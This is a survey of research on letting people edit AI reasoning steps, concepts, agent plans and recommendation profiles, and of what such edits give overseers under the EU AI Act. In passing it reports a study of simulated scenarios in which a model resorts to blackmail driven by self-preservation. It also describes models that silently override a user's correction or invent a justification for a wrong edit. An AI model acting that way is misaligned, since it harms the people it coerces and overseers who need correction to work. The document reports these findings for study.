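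In *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought* (Cai, Chang and Han, 2023), people changed, deleted or added single sentences in solutions written by GPT-3. In one problem, GPT-3 added 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones to get 303, and the person changed the total to 383. In another, it subtracted 9 Skittles from 8 oranges, and the person deleted that sentence. In a third, it counted 47 oaks and 36 willows but gave 47 as the difference, so the person added the subtraction, 47 − 36 = 11. All three edited solutions already contain the answer, so GPT-3 only had to copy it. When a person edits an early step in a long solution, the model has more to do, because it must work out how the edit changes the later steps.

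In *Co-CoT*, Yoo (2025) proposes letting users edit a model's reasoning in conversation. The model numbers its steps, asks whether the user wants to change any, and recalculates only the steps that depend on the change. Yoo gives one worked example, about treating minority dialects fairly, but does not test the design in an experiment or with users.

### Why a model may return to its first answer

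*Deep Interaction* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model can repeat a wrong continuation even after someone corrects the step it followed from, because a small edit leaves the text the model receives nearly unchanged. The paper supports this with a theorem, but the theorem proves only that a model continues in the same way whether it has just written a passage or receives the identical passage in its prompt. It doesn't cover edited passages, so it doesn't show how much an edit will change what the model writes next.

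Another cause is the text that users leave unedited. Zhou and colleagues found that flawed solutions typically begin correctly, go wrong in the middle, and carry the mistake into the final part, though the strategy there may still be sound. Users mostly fix the middle and may leave the rest as it is because checking it takes effort.

Their system, also called Deep Interaction, therefore doesn't simply let the model continue. It compares the original and edited texts and treats each part differently:

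- **Before the edit:** it cuts filler phrases and hides the numbers, so that the model is less likely to repeat a remembered calculation.
- **The edit itself:** it puts the new text in bold.
- **After the edit:** it deletes everything except headings.

A second language model condenses the result, and the solving model receives this short version with the original question and starts afresh.

In one physics problem, a string over pulleys connects a weight of 10 N (newtons, the unit of force) to one of 6 N. The model assumed that both were at rest, calculated two contradictory tensions, and averaged them to get 8 N. A person replaced this reasoning with an explanation that the heavier weight pulls the lighter one along, that they have the same acceleration, and that the net force of 4 N divides between them in proportion to their masses. By that rule, the net force on the lighter weight is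 4 × 6/16 = 1.5 N. The model then solved the problem on the first attempt. The paper describes this edit as free of computational hints, but the edit supplied both the force and the rule for dividing it, which is most of the solution.

The condensing step can also change the meaning of a user's edit. In a check of 617 condensed edits, another language model judged that 87.2% preserved what the user meant. Corrections succeeded in 89.0% of those cases and in 69.6% of the other 79. Users would need to see the condensed version to notice such a change.

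### How much the answer depends on the written reasoning

*Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness, and an edit to an early reasoning step needs both to carry through to the answer. Intra-draft faithfulness means that the conclusion of the written reasoning follows from the steps before it. Draft-to-answer faithfulness means that the final answer follows from the written reasoning. A model could therefore reach its old conclusion despite the edit, or reach the new conclusion but still give the old answer.

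A model can reason faithfully and still reject a person's edit, because the definition of intra-draft faithfulness also covers a model that deliberately corrects an earlier step. Han and colleagues make a similar distinction in RFEval, where they insert flawed reasoning and examine how the model continues. Suppose the inserted step is 7 × 8 = 54. By their definition, a model is faithful if it points out the mistake and continues with 56, or if it uses 54 and gets the wrong answer. If it continues with 56 without acknowledging the mistake, it has made a "silent correction", which counts as unfaithful. If a person had typed 54 on purpose, both the open and the silent correction would override their edit.

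The wording of an edit may also matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) point out that a model can continue from the same point in many ways, so a single edited chain is weak evidence of what a step does. They delete the text after a given point, have the model regenerate it many times, and compare the outcomes. To make a particular change, they pick a continuation that contains it from those the model wrote. In decision-making tasks, edits from outside the model had small and unstable effects compared with this method.

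An interface could use the same idea by offering several versions of a step and letting the person choose one. But the person may not find a version that says what they want, particularly if the model is missing a fact.

Macar and colleagues note that a model may write a deleted step again later in its reasoning, so anyone who deletes a step has to check the rest of the text. They also studied simulated scenarios in which a model resorts to blackmail, and found that sentences about self-preservation had little causal effect on whether it did so. Deleting those sentences might therefore reassure someone without changing the model's behavior much. People also can't edit reasoning that the model doesn't write down.

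### A reasoning tree that asks for input

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, which displays DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree. A second model, GPT-4o, sorts the text into topics and subtopics and marks the points where R1 needs information about the user, such as their travel budget. Hippo shows the tree one branch at a time and pauses at these points for the user's answer. Users can also edit, delete, add or regenerate branches at any time, and R1 then writes its response from the revised reasoning.

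Sixteen people tried Hippo and a plain text display on two personal dilemmas, one of which was whether to step in when ageing parents can no longer manage their money. Both systems let them edit the reasoning. Afterwards they rated each system from 1 to 7. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the two systems were equal.

| Rating | Editable text | Hippo | p |
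|---|---|---|---|
| Control over the reasoning | 4.19 | 5.75 | 0.003 |
| Making sense of its topics | 5.19 | 6.44 | 0.004 |
| Awareness of its assumptions | 4.69 | 6.25 | 0.012 |
| Confidence in their own decision | 5.06 | 6.06 | 0.049 |
| Satisfaction with the response | 5.50 | 6.06 | 0.147 |

People felt more in control with Hippo, although the result for confidence would not remain significant after correcting for the nine questions asked. The ability to edit can't explain the difference, because people could also edit the plain display. One participant said of that display, "I know that I can edit, but I don't know where to start". Everyone answered Hippo's questions, but people rarely changed the tree unprompted, so much of the sense of control probably came from being asked.

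Many answers supplied facts the model could not have known, such as that a friend "tends to gaslight a little", which is closer to steering than to correction. The dilemmas also have no agreed answer, so the study could not measure whether the advice improved. Pang and colleagues asked people how carefully they had read the final response. Seven said they had been more cautious after using Hippo, seven less cautious, and two neither.

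### Spotting the wrong step

People have to find a mistake in a model's reasoning before they can correct it. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 125 undergraduates could do this. Each student checked ten worked solutions to school maths problems and named the faulty step in any solution they rejected. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. One group read ordinary text. The others used one of three interactive formats: text shown one step at a time, simple program code, or a graph with arrows connecting the quantities. All three used colour to link each number to its place in the problem.

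| Format | Right verdict | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Program code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

Each interactive format beat ordinary text on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between individual formats were not statistically significant.

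The verdicts are weaker evidence than they look, because nine in every ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected them all without reading would have scored 90%, higher than any group's average. Finding the wrong step is a better test because it requires following the reasoning. Each student saw only one correct solution, so the results also give little information about false alarms. These matter a great deal for editing, because someone who "corrects" a sound step can spoil a right answer. The students could not edit the solutions, so the results don't show how many of the errors they found they could have fixed.

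### Corrected reasoning and better answers

Cai and colleagues measured whether people's edits improved the answers. GPT-3 wrote five solutions to each problem, and people looked only at the 40% of problems where the five answers disagreed most. They corrected the most probable solution, and GPT-3 then answered again. This raised accuracy on arithmetic problems by an average of 4.68 points.

Taking the most common of the five answers is much cheaper and needs no human help. The table compares the two methods on five of the twelve datasets. It also gives the accuracy when people checked the reasoning for every problem, and the share of GPT-3's errors that changing, adding or deleting a step could not fix.

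| Task | GPT-3 alone | Majority vote | Human edits | Both | Humans check all, no vote | Errors edits can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 63.8% | 84% |
| Short maths problems (SVAMP) | 68.0% | 75.7% | 74.6% | 80.1% | 77.5% | 70% |
| Common-sense questions | 72.3% | 76.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% | 74.6% | 92% |
| Joining the last letters of words | 49.2% | 54.4% | 75.4% | 78.4% | 93.8% | 12% |
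| Tracking coin flips | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 93.2% | 81.4% | 100% |

Human edits worked very well for joining letters, where the model had the right method but made a mistake in a step. They did not help on the coin flips, although the vote gained almost 12 points there. The paper states that editing steps can fix most faulty solutions, but by its own counts this is false on nine of the twelve datasets. The remaining errors included misread questions and entirely wrong approaches. A person could rewrite such a solution from scratch, but the model would then contribute very little.

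Edits did save time. On GSM8K, correcting the faulty steps took 45 seconds per problem, compared with 77 for correcting the entire solution. On another set of simple problems, people working alone were right 93.2% of the time and took 60 seconds per problem. Combining edits with voting gave 94.1% accuracy and took an average of 16.8 seconds per problem, because people looked at fewer than half of the problems.

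Newer models rarely make slips like GPT-3's, so Zhou, Zhang and colleagues tested Deep Interaction on 20,000 harder maths and science questions. They compared edits with ordinary dialogue, in which the user explains the mistake in a follow-up message. The main model, Qwen-VL-Max, initially solved 54.2% of the questions. One round of correction raised this to 65.2% with dialogue and 74.9% with edits, so a single message fixed 24% of the failures and a single edit fixed 45%. After four rounds, the totals were 80.4% with dialogue and 86.7% with edits. An "expert" version reached 92.4%, but in that version users could do some of the calculations themselves.

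The advantage over dialogue was smaller for weaker models. On Chinese university entrance questions, it was 4.2 points after one round for a 72-billion-parameter model and 1.2 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. Another method based on step-by-step interaction nearly matched Deep Interaction after five rounds, at 96.1% compared with 96.8%.

In most of these tests, a program that could see the reference solutions took the user's place, so the results mainly describe oracle corrections. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues compared the program with students from highly ranked universities on 200 difficult problems. By the fourth round, the students had solved 172 and the program 150. The program's totals after each round were exactly 0, 50, 100 and 150, which suggests that the researchers picked the problems by how many rounds the program needed. The program may match the students less closely on other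 problems.

The paper also gives an example of a bad correction that led to the right answer. The question used a graph of voltage against current for two batteries, where a steeper line means a higher internal resistance. In the dialogue version, the model misread which line was steeper, then received feedback that steeper lines mean lower resistance, which is false. The model accepted this, and the two mistakes cancelled out, so it chose the correct option. In the edited version, the model read the lines correctly and kept the true rule. Both versions would have received the same score on a test that checked only the final answer.

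The paper reports a preliminary trial with real users but does not give the number of participants. Editing took 28% less time than correcting the model through dialogue, and overall satisfaction rose from 6.0 to 7.6. This suggests that editing is more pleasant and less work, but the trial did not measure whether users got better answers. The researchers also warn that the model may invent a justification for a wrong edit.

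### Explanations of database queries

The strongest evidence that people's edits can improve an output comes from a narrower task, turning English questions into queries in the database language SQL. *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool called STEPS that writes a query, then explains each clause in plain English, in the order the database will run them. A user who wants only adults in the results, for example, can correct the age limit in the explanation without knowing SQL.

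STEPS has two advantages over free-form reasoning. First, fixed rules produce the explanation from the query, so the steps that people read describe what the query will do. Second, when someone edits a step, STEPS rewrites only the matching clause, apart from small repairs that make the clauses fit together. For simple changes, such as a different column name, it doesn't need a neural network. The system therefore has little opportunity to repeat its original mistake.

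Twenty-four people used STEPS and two older tools, with ten minutes and eight tasks for each.

| Tool | How users correct the query | Tasks finished | Tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISP | Answer yes-or-no questions | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| DIY | Choose from drop-down menus | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| STEPS | Edit the explanation | 6.7 | 5.7 |

People also reported more confidence and less mental effort with STEPS, so in this study their confidence matched their results. Those who had never used SQL did about as well as the others, although only four participants were fluent in it. Since all three tools allowed some form of correction, the experiment can't separate the benefit of editing from the benefit of a readable explanation.

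About 86% of the queries that people finished with STEPS were correct. A simulated user who spotted and clearly described every error raised accuracy from 57.6% to 97.9%. The two tests differ in other ways, but real users left some mistakes in place. They often failed to say which table they meant when two tables had a column with the same name.

### Plans for an agent

Editing an agent's plan changes what the agent does, and people may find this harder to judge than a sum or a query. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) gave 248 people an agent based on GPT-3.5 and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Three of the agent's plans were correct and three were flawed. Some participants could edit the plan before the agent started, some could approve or change each action as it worked, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

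| Edit the plan? | Change the actions? | Plan quality (1 to 5) | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 3.8 | 54% |
| No | Yes | 3.8 | 53% |
| Yes | No | 3.6 | 47% |
| Yes | Yes | 3.7 | 56% |

On average, editing made the plans slightly worse, and none of the differences in overall results was statistically significant. But editing helped on some tasks and hurt on others. In a currency exchange task, the original plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent carried out only one of them. Nobody got the right result without editing the plan, and 10% to 13% did with editing. In an alarm-setting task, the original plan was already correct, and editing it reduced success from 95% to 75% among people who could not change the actions, and from 89% to 82% among those who could.

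When the task was to plan a trip to Japan, the agent's plan was fine, but the agent often went on to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could fix this mistake only at that later stage, by changing the agent's actions. Among people who could not edit the plan, the option to change actions raised success from 6% to 23%.

The study also measured whether people could tell a good plan from a bad one by asking whether they trusted each plan. For the three flawed plans, no group's judgments were more than 27% correct, and one group's were only 3% correct for the plan to book a television repair. Being able to edit a plan did not help people judge it, and increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

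Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and they deleted steps about twice as often as they added them. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans mislead people into trusting an agent that is wrong. A newer agent would probably write correct plans more often, so people would have fewer mistakes to fix and more chances to introduce one.

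## What happens when real people make the corrections

In most experiments on correcting concepts, a program, not a person, replaces the model's values with the true ones. The program corrects every mistake, including plausible ones that people would miss, while people also get tired and unsure. The resulting gains are therefore closer to an upper limit than to an estimate of what people would achieve.

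### "Human intervention" without humans

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) replaces the list of concepts with captions. A vision-language model describes an image several times, software removes the class names, and a text classifier picks the class from the remaining words. The researchers tested what they call human intervention by adding one phrase to each caption and running the classifier again. This raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on images from the 20 classes that the classifier got wrong most often in each dataset.

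| Images | Original captions | With one added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

Software, not a person, picked the phrases. It ranked the phrases for each class by how far the classifier's score for that class fell when they were hidden in the training captions. It then looked up each image's correct class and added the top-ranked phrase for that class. The added phrase therefore strongly favors the right answer, whether or not it is true of the image. Anyone who knew enough to choose it would already know the class. Even with this hint, the classifier got more than four in ten of the bird images wrong.

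The experiment shows that editing the text changes the classifier's answer. A useful further test would have been to add the top phrase of a wrong class, to see whether misleading edits change the answer just as readily.

Balloli, Beery and Bondi-Kelly (2024), in *Are They the Same Picture?*, simulate corrections for image search. Given a photograph of a bird, their system looks for others of the same species, and its success rate approaches 100% as a program corrects more concepts. But the program corrects every photograph in the collection as well as the one used for the search, so a real user would have to check up to 112 attributes on thousands of photographs. If the labels describe species, as in the set-up of Koh and colleagues, full correction also gives every photograph of a species the same list of concepts, which makes matching them trivial.

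### Dermatologists and blackjack players

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran two classification studies, which they describe as the first human studies of concept bottleneck models in a shared task.

In the first study, 12 doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology each looked at ten photographs and decided whether each showed malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As a second opinion, they saw a model's predictions, which were based on 22 clinical concepts such as "plaque" and "scale" and were right for seven of the ten photographs. Each concept had a slider, and moving it updated the prediction at once. Half the participants also saw heat maps of the image regions that influenced the predictions.

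In the second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played 14 games of blackjack with a model's advice. The model read the cards from a picture, predicted concepts such as the total of the player's hand, and recommended a move. The researchers scored moves against a published strategy guide, so luck did not affect the scores. Half the players had a model that was 98.9% accurate, and the other half had one that was 81.3% accurate because it had learned from cards with differently drawn aces and sevens. Half of each group had sliders.

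| | Dermatology | Blackjack |
|---|---|---|
| People with sliders | 12 | 52 |
| People who used them | 7 | 23 |
| Edits | 93 | 243 |
| Photographs or moves with at least one edit | 32 | 60 |
| Edits classed as error correction | 48 | 83 |
| Edits classed as exploration | 45 | 160 |
| Edits that changed the model's answer | 14 | 29 |

Furby and colleagues count an edit as error correction if the person moved the slider once and left it within 0.1 of either end. All other edits, such as moving a slider back and forth to see what the model does, count as exploration. The rule is rough, since a doctor who is 80% sure of a concept and leaves the slider at 0.8 counts as exploring. Still, much of the editing was clearly not meant to correct errors. In blackjack, players mostly corrected the less accurate model, which received 72 of the 83 corrections.

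The doctors who used the sliders got 55 of 70 diagnoses right (78.6%), and the others got 39 of 50 (78.0%, p = 0.46). The sample is too small to rule out a real effect. Given the standard errors, the result is compatible with a true difference of about ten points in either direction. The comparison also groups diagnoses by whether the doctor ever used the sliders. The seven doctors who did used them on only 32 of their 70 photographs, so more than half of the diagnoses counted as "with interventions" involved none. And because the doctors chose whether to edit, the two groups may have differed in confidence or care to begin with.

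The blackjack results are less tidy. The table shows the share of moves that matched the strategy guide.

| What players had | More accurate model | Less accurate model |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Concepts, no sliders | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Sliders, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Sliders, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| Sliders and heat maps, not used | 83.4% | 83.5% |
| Sliders and heat maps, used | 83.4% | 86.6% |

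Overall, players who edited concepts scored 84.7% and the rest scored 83.3%. (The paper's summary rows reverse these figures, which must be a labeling error because all four groups of editors scored above 83.3%.) Editors' scores did not differ significantly from those of players who left their sliders alone (p = 0.195) or players who had no sliders (p = 0.27). Editing seems to have helped with the less accurate model but not with the other, which makes sense because a model that is almost always right makes few mistakes to correct. Simply showing people the concepts improved accuracy significantly (p = 0.042).

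Players agreed with the model on 86.7% of the moves where they had edited something and 77.1% of the others, a statistically significant difference. Furby and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of trust and warn that editing can lead to too much trust. But their measure counts agreement with any recommendation the model gave along the way, so a player who moved the sliders until the model recommended what she already wanted to do would count as agreeing. Players agreed with the model's first recommendation on 46 of the 60 edited moves and with its last on 50. The doctors agreed with the first 21 out of 32 times, and with the last equally often.

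The edits mostly made the concept lists more accurate, but the model's own answers mostly didn't improve, except with the less accurate blackjack model. Furby and colleagues suspect that the models rely on different concepts from those people care about. If a doctor corrects features that she considers important but the model gives little weight, its output will barely change. Leakage could produce the same pattern, and the study's results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

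### Where people's edits did help

Mysore, Jasim and colleagues (2023) got a much better result with a system that recommends research papers, described in *Editable User Profiles for Controllable Text Recommendations*. Furby and colleagues cite this result as a reason for optimism. The system starts from 20 to 25 papers related to a user's interests, describes them with a short list of phrases, and assigns sentences from the papers to each phrase. It then ranks new papers by how well they match those sentences. A user can add, delete or rename phrases, or mark the ones to focus on or exclude.

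Twenty computer science researchers tried it and saved the papers they wanted to read. They also used a comparison system without phrases, where they could only choose which starting papers to include. The three scores below run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the saved papers appear nearer the top of the list.

| Score | Editable phrases | Comparison system |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the first saved paper | 70.8 → 90.0 | 67.0 → 85.4 |
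| Ranking of the top 5 | 50.9 → 74.8 | 48.3 → 67.5 |
| Ranking of the top 20 | 71.7 → 86.2 | 69.2 → 82.0 |

These are the gains of 20% to 47% that Furby and colleagues quote. The comparison system gained 18% to 40%, which was not a statistically significant difference. Adjusting the recommender clearly helped, but 20 people were too few to show that readable concepts were a better way to adjust it. The starting sets also left plenty of room for improvement, because the researchers built them partly at random so that some of the papers would be unwanted.

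Each person corrected the list of phrases, deleting about five and adding about one, before the system produced its "initial" recommendations. The gains come from what people did afterward, which was mostly to mark phrases to focus on or exclude. Those marks steer the recommendations rather than correct the phrases, so the study provides little evidence of how much the corrections themselves helped.

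*Bridging Personalization and Control in Scientific Personalized Search* (2024) applies editable profiles to searching for scientific papers. Two computer scientists improved the results by editing profiles for 45 queries, but the profiles came from a dataset and were not their own.

*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest system of this kind, the editable lists of interests that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. When 393 users reviewed the lists, they judged about 88.5% of the interests accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, at 41%, was that the user had watched such content without being interested in it, which no answer key could have shown.

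When Instagram users added interests, on average 79.6% of the new interests led to a matching video the same day. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway. In a randomised test, turning off everything that acts on an added interest lowered a similar measure by 33.5 points. Users liked the matching videos more often than other recommendations (11.55% against 9.90%), but they also skipped them slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. The effect of removing an interest is harder to judge, because Guo and colleagues report only that removed interests reappeared 11.8% less often with an extra filter than with the existing one.

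### Why recommendations differ from diagnoses

A user who removes "reality TV" from her interests can hardly be wrong about it, and her own choices determine whether the new list is better. She also gives the system information it had no way to get. A doctor who changes "plaque" is looking at the same photograph the model was given, and she can be wrong because what the growth is doesn't depend on her judgment or the model's output. People who correct an explanation of a database query are more like the user, since they know what they meant to ask.

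Editing the profile helps a researcher rank 100,000 papers, which nobody could do by hand. The dermatologists, by contrast, wrote their own diagnoses, so once they had noticed a wrong concept, correcting it showed them only what the model would have predicted without the mistake.

None of these studies tested a system that generates text or images. Like the researcher, a radiologist using a report generator would save work with each edit, but she could also be wrong, as the dermatologist could.

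### Corrections from people who are unsure

People often know that they may be wrong, and a slider lets them express that doubt. If the radiologist in the invented X-ray example is only 60% sure that the heart is enlarged and enters 0.6 instead of 1, the probability of heart failure becomes 61% instead of 78%. The lower probability sensibly reflects her doubt, but both figures exceed the 50% threshold, so the report would name heart failure either way and would not show that she was unsure.

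Trained networks may respond less sensibly. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) tested classifiers on four sets of uncertain labels.

| Dataset | Task | Source of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| UMNIST | Add up handwritten digits | Simulated |
| CheXpert | Decide whether a chest X-ray is free of findings | Simulated |
| CUB | Name a bird's species | Annotators marked answers "guessing", "probably" or "definitely" |
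| CUB-S | Name a bird's species | 89 online workers gave probabilities |

When corrections included simulated uncertainty, models trained only on definite labels gained much less from them, even when the uncertainty was low. Training on softer labels, such as 0.8 in place of 1, restored some of the benefit. It helped most when users' certainty differed from that of the training labels. However, Collins and colleagues found that labels that were too soft made the models worse.

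Words such as "probably" are also a problem because someone has to turn them into numbers. Collins and colleagues tried several values, and the choice sometimes changed accuracy dramatically. They also had to decide which alternatives the doubt applied to. Someone who says a beak is "probably" dagger-shaped may think it could instead be pointed but be certain that it isn't rounded. Spreading the doubt over every possible shape made the correction much less useful.

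For CUB-S, workers ticked the options they thought possible and dragged a bar to show how likely each one was. Each worker described two photographs, which produced 4,984 answers in all. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, although many easy zeros for rare colours such as purple inflate the measured accuracy. Workers tended to set low probabilities too low and high ones too high, and often entered 0 or 100.

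When the researchers entered these answers as corrections, the models became less accurate. Some answers changed a wrong species to the right one, but others did the reverse, even though the program choosing which answers to use could check how each would affect accuracy. Models trained on the older "probably" labels lost less accuracy. The test was hard, because about half the photographs were ones that the models consistently got wrong. It also differed from real correction, because the workers described the birds without seeing a model's predictions, and someone who sees a prediction first may be inclined to agree with it.

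Collins and colleagues also compared two kinds of correction from the original bird data. Accuracy was markedly higher with labels averaged over a whole species, which Koh and colleagues used, than with individual annotators' answers about the photograph being classified. This is direct evidence that the usual bird experiments overstate how much a person's corrections could help.

### Models that decide when to ask

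If people are sometimes wrong, software should ask them only when they are likely to do better than the model. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the model an extra option for each concept and for the final answer, which is to leave it to a person. In the objective behind their training method, any mistake costs 1, whoever makes it, and each question costs λ. The model should therefore ask when

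model's chance of error > person's chance of error + λ

For example, suppose the model has a 30% chance of getting a concept wrong and the person has a 10% chance. With λ at 0.1, the expected loss is 0.2 if the model defers to the person and 0.3 if it doesn't, so it defers. With λ at 0.25, the expected loss from deferring rises to 0.35, so the model uses its own prediction. To learn when to defer, the model needs training examples that include the person's answers, because it has to predict their mistakes as well as its own.

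One test used 10,000 small photographs in ten classes, with real people's answers for the class and perfect answers for the concepts. The concepts could not distinguish some classes, such as deer and cats. When requests for help carried no penalty, the system reached 98.4% accuracy while giving the final answer itself in 82% of cases. Accuracy was 91.9% when help was available only for the final answer and 90.7% when it was available only for concepts. With a high penalty (λ = 0.5), accuracy fell to 82.9%, below the 87.8% of a black-box model that could also get help.

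The bird test is more relevant to correction because the simulated people could be wrong about concepts. When they could be, being able to ask about concepts gave no advantage over asking only about the species. Pugnana and colleagues do show a photograph of a sparrow for which asking about five of the 112 concepts corrected the predicted species, even though some of the answers were wrong. But grass partly hid the bird's underside and its back was barely visible, so a person could hardly see these features better than the model could.

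Asking too often can also make a system look better than it is. When the penalty for asking was very small, the bird model had the simulated person name almost every species. That person was always right, so the model scored nearly 100%. Accuracy therefore means little here unless we also know what share of the answers the model gave itself.

DeCoDe, the system by He and colleagues, uses the predicted concepts to decide whether to rely on its own answer, an expert's, or a combination of the two. The expert supplies the final label and does not edit concepts. To simulate experts of different quality, the researchers made 10%, 30% or 50% of the expert labels wrong. The option to combine answers mattered most when the experts were poor, since a version without it lost much more accuracy as it relied more on the experts.

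DeCoDe's lead over the other methods was largest on celebrity faces, which the model had to sort into 256 classes using six concepts. The model predicted the concepts with 90.7% accuracy but picked the right class only 35.3% of the time. DeCoDe kept improving as experts took part in more cases, while the other methods levelled off or declined. Six yes-or-no concepts have only 64 combinations, too few to tell 256 classes apart, so asking a person for the class itself was probably a better use of their time than asking them to correct concepts.

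The simulated experts made their mistakes at random, which probably makes combining answers look more useful than it would be in practice. Collins and colleagues point out that cases that are hard for a model may also be hard for people.

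## What an editable intermediate step gives an overseer

A user edits a concept to improve the output for one case, while an overseer, such as the head of a radiology department or a bank's compliance officer, is responsible for everything the system produces, including cases nobody checked. Overseers may want four powers: to see the intermediate step, to veto an item, to change an item, and to make the change persist. A system described as "editable" may provide only some of these.

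### Four powers and what each requires

Seeing an intermediate step helps an overseer control the output only if the model generates the output from what the overseer sees. Customers of commercial language models often can't see the full reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares AI vendors' documentation. OpenAI gives customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic can return the full text or a summary, but several of its recent models return neither by default. Deleting a sentence from a summary doesn't change the underlying reasoning.

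A veto works only if the vetoed item can't reach the output by another route, such as a residual channel, a retrieved document or a related concept. A change works if the output reflects it and otherwise stays the same. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* sets the standard that edits should have predictable and beneficial effects. An overseer can't always get both effects, because some edits are mistaken.

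A lasting change has to work on inputs nobody has seen yet. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that a reliable repair needs a part of the model that does the same job every time, predictable effects when someone alters it, and clear criteria for success. Many features that researchers find inside language models do not meet these requirements. In one case the paper cites, researchers used chat conversations to identify a feature for refusing requests, but it did not carry over to ordinary web text. An overseer who had tested a change to that feature only on chats would have missed this failure.

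| Design | See | Veto | Change | Make it last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with a strict bottleneck | All concept scores | Yes, though 0 may mean "absent" | Yes | Only with a memory or retraining |
| Checklist with a rule in software | All answers | If the rule allows blanks | Yes | By rewriting the rule |
| FROST's entity chains | The whole plan | Partly, since the model still reads the document | Mostly | No |
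| Steerling-8B | Named concepts, but not everything else | By suppression | By injection | While the software keeps the setting |
| Meta's lists of interests | The listed interests | Partly, since removed interests can reappear | By adding interests | For one user |
| Free-form reasoning | Full text, a summary or nothing | Partly, since the model may write a deleted step again | Sometimes | No |

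The checklist gives the firmest control, but it only works where a fixed rule can produce the output.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. In proportion to the risk, those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, and stay aware of the tendency to trust it automatically. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, disregard or override its output, and intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

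These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says the high-risk rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include ranking job applicants and grading students, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original Act included medical devices among those products, so an X-ray system would probably fall under the later date. A 2026 amendment postponed both dates but left the oversight duties for Annex III systems unchanged, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the amendment more cosmetic than real and says it mainly bought time.

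A system could satisfy Article 14 without an editable concept list. A recruiter who can throw out the software's ranking and write her own can already override the output. An editable list would probably not satisfy the article on its own. Editing a concept is one way to intervene in the system's operation, but the recruiter would still need to be able to reject the edited ranking, which may be wrong for a reason that isn't on the list.

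The list helps more with interpreting the output, since it shows which concepts the system has predicted. It may make the duty to stay alert harder to meet, because the blackjack players agreed with the model more often on moves where they had edited something. A provider that offers concept editing as its way to override the system would also have to show that the output follows the edits, since a model can produce its output without relying on the list.

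Providers have little official guidance on any of this. Under the Act, a system that meets a harmonised European standard is presumed to comply, but by October 2026 only one such standard, on quality management, had been published, and the others were still in development.

### Why correcting cases does not repair a systematic fault

Overriding an output deals with one case at a time. Suppose a classifier has learned to tell waterbirds from landbirds using photographs in which most waterbirds are near water and most landbirds are in woods. It then labels a duck in a forest "landbird". Its concept list may be entirely accurate, because the photograph does show a forest, so the overseer has no wrong entry to correct. The final stage relies too much on "forest". She could veto that concept for this photograph, but she would have to do it again for the next photograph like it.

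Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, let people remove a concept from the whole model instead. Removal alone may not be enough. The remaining concepts can carry some of the same information, as "green" does for "forest", and a model that relied on backgrounds may have learned too little about the birds. Their method, CBDebug, therefore retrains the model in a way that makes the removed concepts useless for predicting the answer:

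1. The software scores every training photograph for the concepts that people removed.
2. It pairs each photograph's scores with its label, makes a second set of pairs with the labels shuffled, and trains a small classifier to tell the two sets apart. If η is the estimated probability that a pair comes from the shuffled set, the photograph gets the weight η ÷ (1 − η).
3. It alters some photographs, mostly those with low weights, by mixing in a picture of an unwanted concept. A waterbird on a lake might gain some bamboo but keep its label.
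4. The model trains again on the weighted and altered photographs.

In an invented example, 45 of 50 waterbirds are on water and 5 are on land, while 45 of 50 landbirds are on land and 5 are on water. Shuffling the labels would put about 25 photographs in each of the four combinations. For a waterbird on land, η is 25 ÷ (25 + 5), or 0.83, which gives a weight of 5. For a waterbird on water, η is 25 ÷ (25 + 45), or 0.36, which gives a weight of 0.56. With these weights, the 5 rare photographs count as much in total as the 45 common ones, 25 each, so the background no longer predicts the bird.

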